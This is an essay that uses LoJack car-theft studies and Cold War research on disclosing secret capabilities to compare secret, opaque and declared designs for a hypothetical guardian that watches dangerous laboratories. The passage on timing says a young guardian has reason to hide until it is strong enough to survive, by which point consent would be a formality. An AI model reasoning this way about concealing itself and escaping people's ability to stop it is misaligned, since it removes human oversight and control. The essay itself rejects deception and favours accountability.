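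LoJack is a small radio transmitter that installers hide in one of many possible places in a car. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it is there. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from an American economics institute, reports that police recovered about 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with about 60% of stolen cars in general. LoJack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and was sold in 12 American markets by the end of 1994.

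In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) studied what happened to car theft where LoJack became available. Their data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people each from 1981 to 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides about the study. The company needed an agreement with the police in each place, so LoJack arrived in different cities in different years. This let them compare cities that had LoJack with cities that did not yet have it, while allowing for differences in their economies, policing and share of young people.

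Car theft fell sharply in the central cities that had LoJack and more modestly in the rest of the state. For about every three devices installed in a central city, there was one fewer car theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary. Ayres and Levitt estimated that each additional device brought society benefits worth about fifteen times its cost. The buyer received less than a tenth of the benefit, because thieves could not tell which cars had the device and so stole fewer cars overall.

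This is a large effect, given that only about 2% of cars had LoJack five years after it was introduced in a city. The explanation given in the slides is that professional thieves steal many cars. If 3% of cars have LoJack, a thief who steals 50 a year has a 78% chance of taking at least one that has it. The signal may then lead the police to the chop shop, the garage where he and others sell cars for parts. In Los Angeles alone, the police used LoJack to break up 53 chop shops.

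NBER reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area after LoJack arrived. These are total declines from a time when crime was changing quickly, so other causes probably contributed. The cities that got LoJack also had more car theft than average to begin with, so theft there had further to fall.

Later evidence from Mexico shows how important it was to hide which cars had the device. Ford installed LoJack in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for those cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without LoJack, so roughly a fifth of the thefts prevented had only moved elsewhere.

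The only secret about LoJack was which cars had it, so it is not a case of opacity, even though it is hidden. The company sold it openly, and the police admitted using it. Thieves knew exactly which act would set it off, and people who did not steal cars had nothing to fear from it.

A secret guardian would catch people without deterring them, as LoJack did in one car theft. *freakonomics of car theft* (Ayres, 2007) describes a night Ayres spent with the police in New Haven, Connecticut, tracking a stolen car to a house. The thief turned out to be the owner's cousin. The owner had bought the car used, did not know it contained LoJack, and had arranged the theft to collect the insurance money. LoJack caught them both but had deterred neither.

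A guardian could copy LoJack by announcing that it watched some laboratories and not saying which. Plotters would not know which laboratories were unwatched, so they could not move to one the way the Mexican thieves moved to other states. But LoJack deters professional thieves largely because they steal so many cars. A group that plans to release one virus would run the risk only once, and a 3% chance of being caught would not deter it. So the guardian would have to watch nearly all dangerous laboratories, or let people believe that it did.

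### What to show and what to hide

*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long 2020) offers a more general test of when a secret capability is worth revealing. It finds that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it with another, and when the enemy's ability to counter it is doubtful. Its main case is American tracking of Soviet submarines during the Cold War.

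Their earlier essay gives an example of each choice. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and Moscow lied about it, the Reagan administration released American recordings of Soviet air defence radio traffic to prove the lie. The Americans had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were too slow and bureaucratic to change their communications easily. By contrast, the United States allegedly had a programme in the early 1980s to disrupt the Soviet military's command systems. It kept this secret because the Soviets could fairly easily have repaired the weaknesses the programme relied on.

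On this test, a guardian should be willing to reveal that it exists, because plotters could not do much with that knowledge alone. Similarly, car thieves who read about LoJack could not remove it from a city. The guardian should hide any method that plotters could easily avoid once they knew about it, at least until it had a substitute.

Announcing a secret capability may not persuade anyone, though. In *Dr. Strangelove*, an American general dismisses the doomsday machine as a trick, and Green and Long think that real adversaries would react similarly to an unproven claim. A guardian could prove its capability by showing what it can do without revealing how. For example, it could name a missile test in advance, with the government's permission, and stop the missile from launching while observers watched.

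In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's study, Holmes (2020) similarly argues that a navy can show it is able to hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. He also warns that weapons kept completely secret may perform badly, because their users never practise with them under realistic conditions. A guardian that had to avoid notice would have the same trouble rehearsing anything as conspicuous as disabling a missile force.

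In the 1980s, the United States similarly let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect on radar, while apparently feeding them false information about why. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter stealth. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken uses two of these aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, as examples of how a government can reveal new weapons for strategic effect.

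A guardian should not copy the lying. Soviet generals expected the Pentagon to deceive them, but ordinary people would stop believing a guardian's assurances if they caught it in a lie. It would do better to openly refuse to describe its methods. A small group of inspectors could examine those methods in private and report whether the guardian kept to its rules, although the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

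Timing is the hardest part of this course. A young guardian would fail Green and Long's test because its enemies could respond to the news by destroying it, which is a reason to hide until it is strong enough to survive. But people could no longer stop it by then, so asking for their consent would be close to a formality. Its builders could reduce this problem by telling several rival governments early and giving each a share in overseeing the project, though one of them might sabotage it or try to seize it.

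In the comparison below, the declared guardian has announced its existence and its rules but keeps its methods secret.

| | Secret guardian | Opaque guardian | Declared guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deterrence** | None, because nobody suspects it | Depends on how strongly people suspect it and what they think it forbids | Potentially strong, if it proves what it can do |
| **Assurance** | None, though nobody feels the lack until it is exposed | None, so innocent people have to guess whether they are safe | Can say whom it will leave alone, and people can compare this with its record |
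| **Accountability** | None | Almost none, because people can't tell its decisions from accidents | Possible, if it accepts a body that can overrule it |
| **Exposure to attack** | Low until someone discovers it | Hard to find, but suspicion may lead states to attack it or innocent parties | High while it is weak, and low once an attack looks hopeless |
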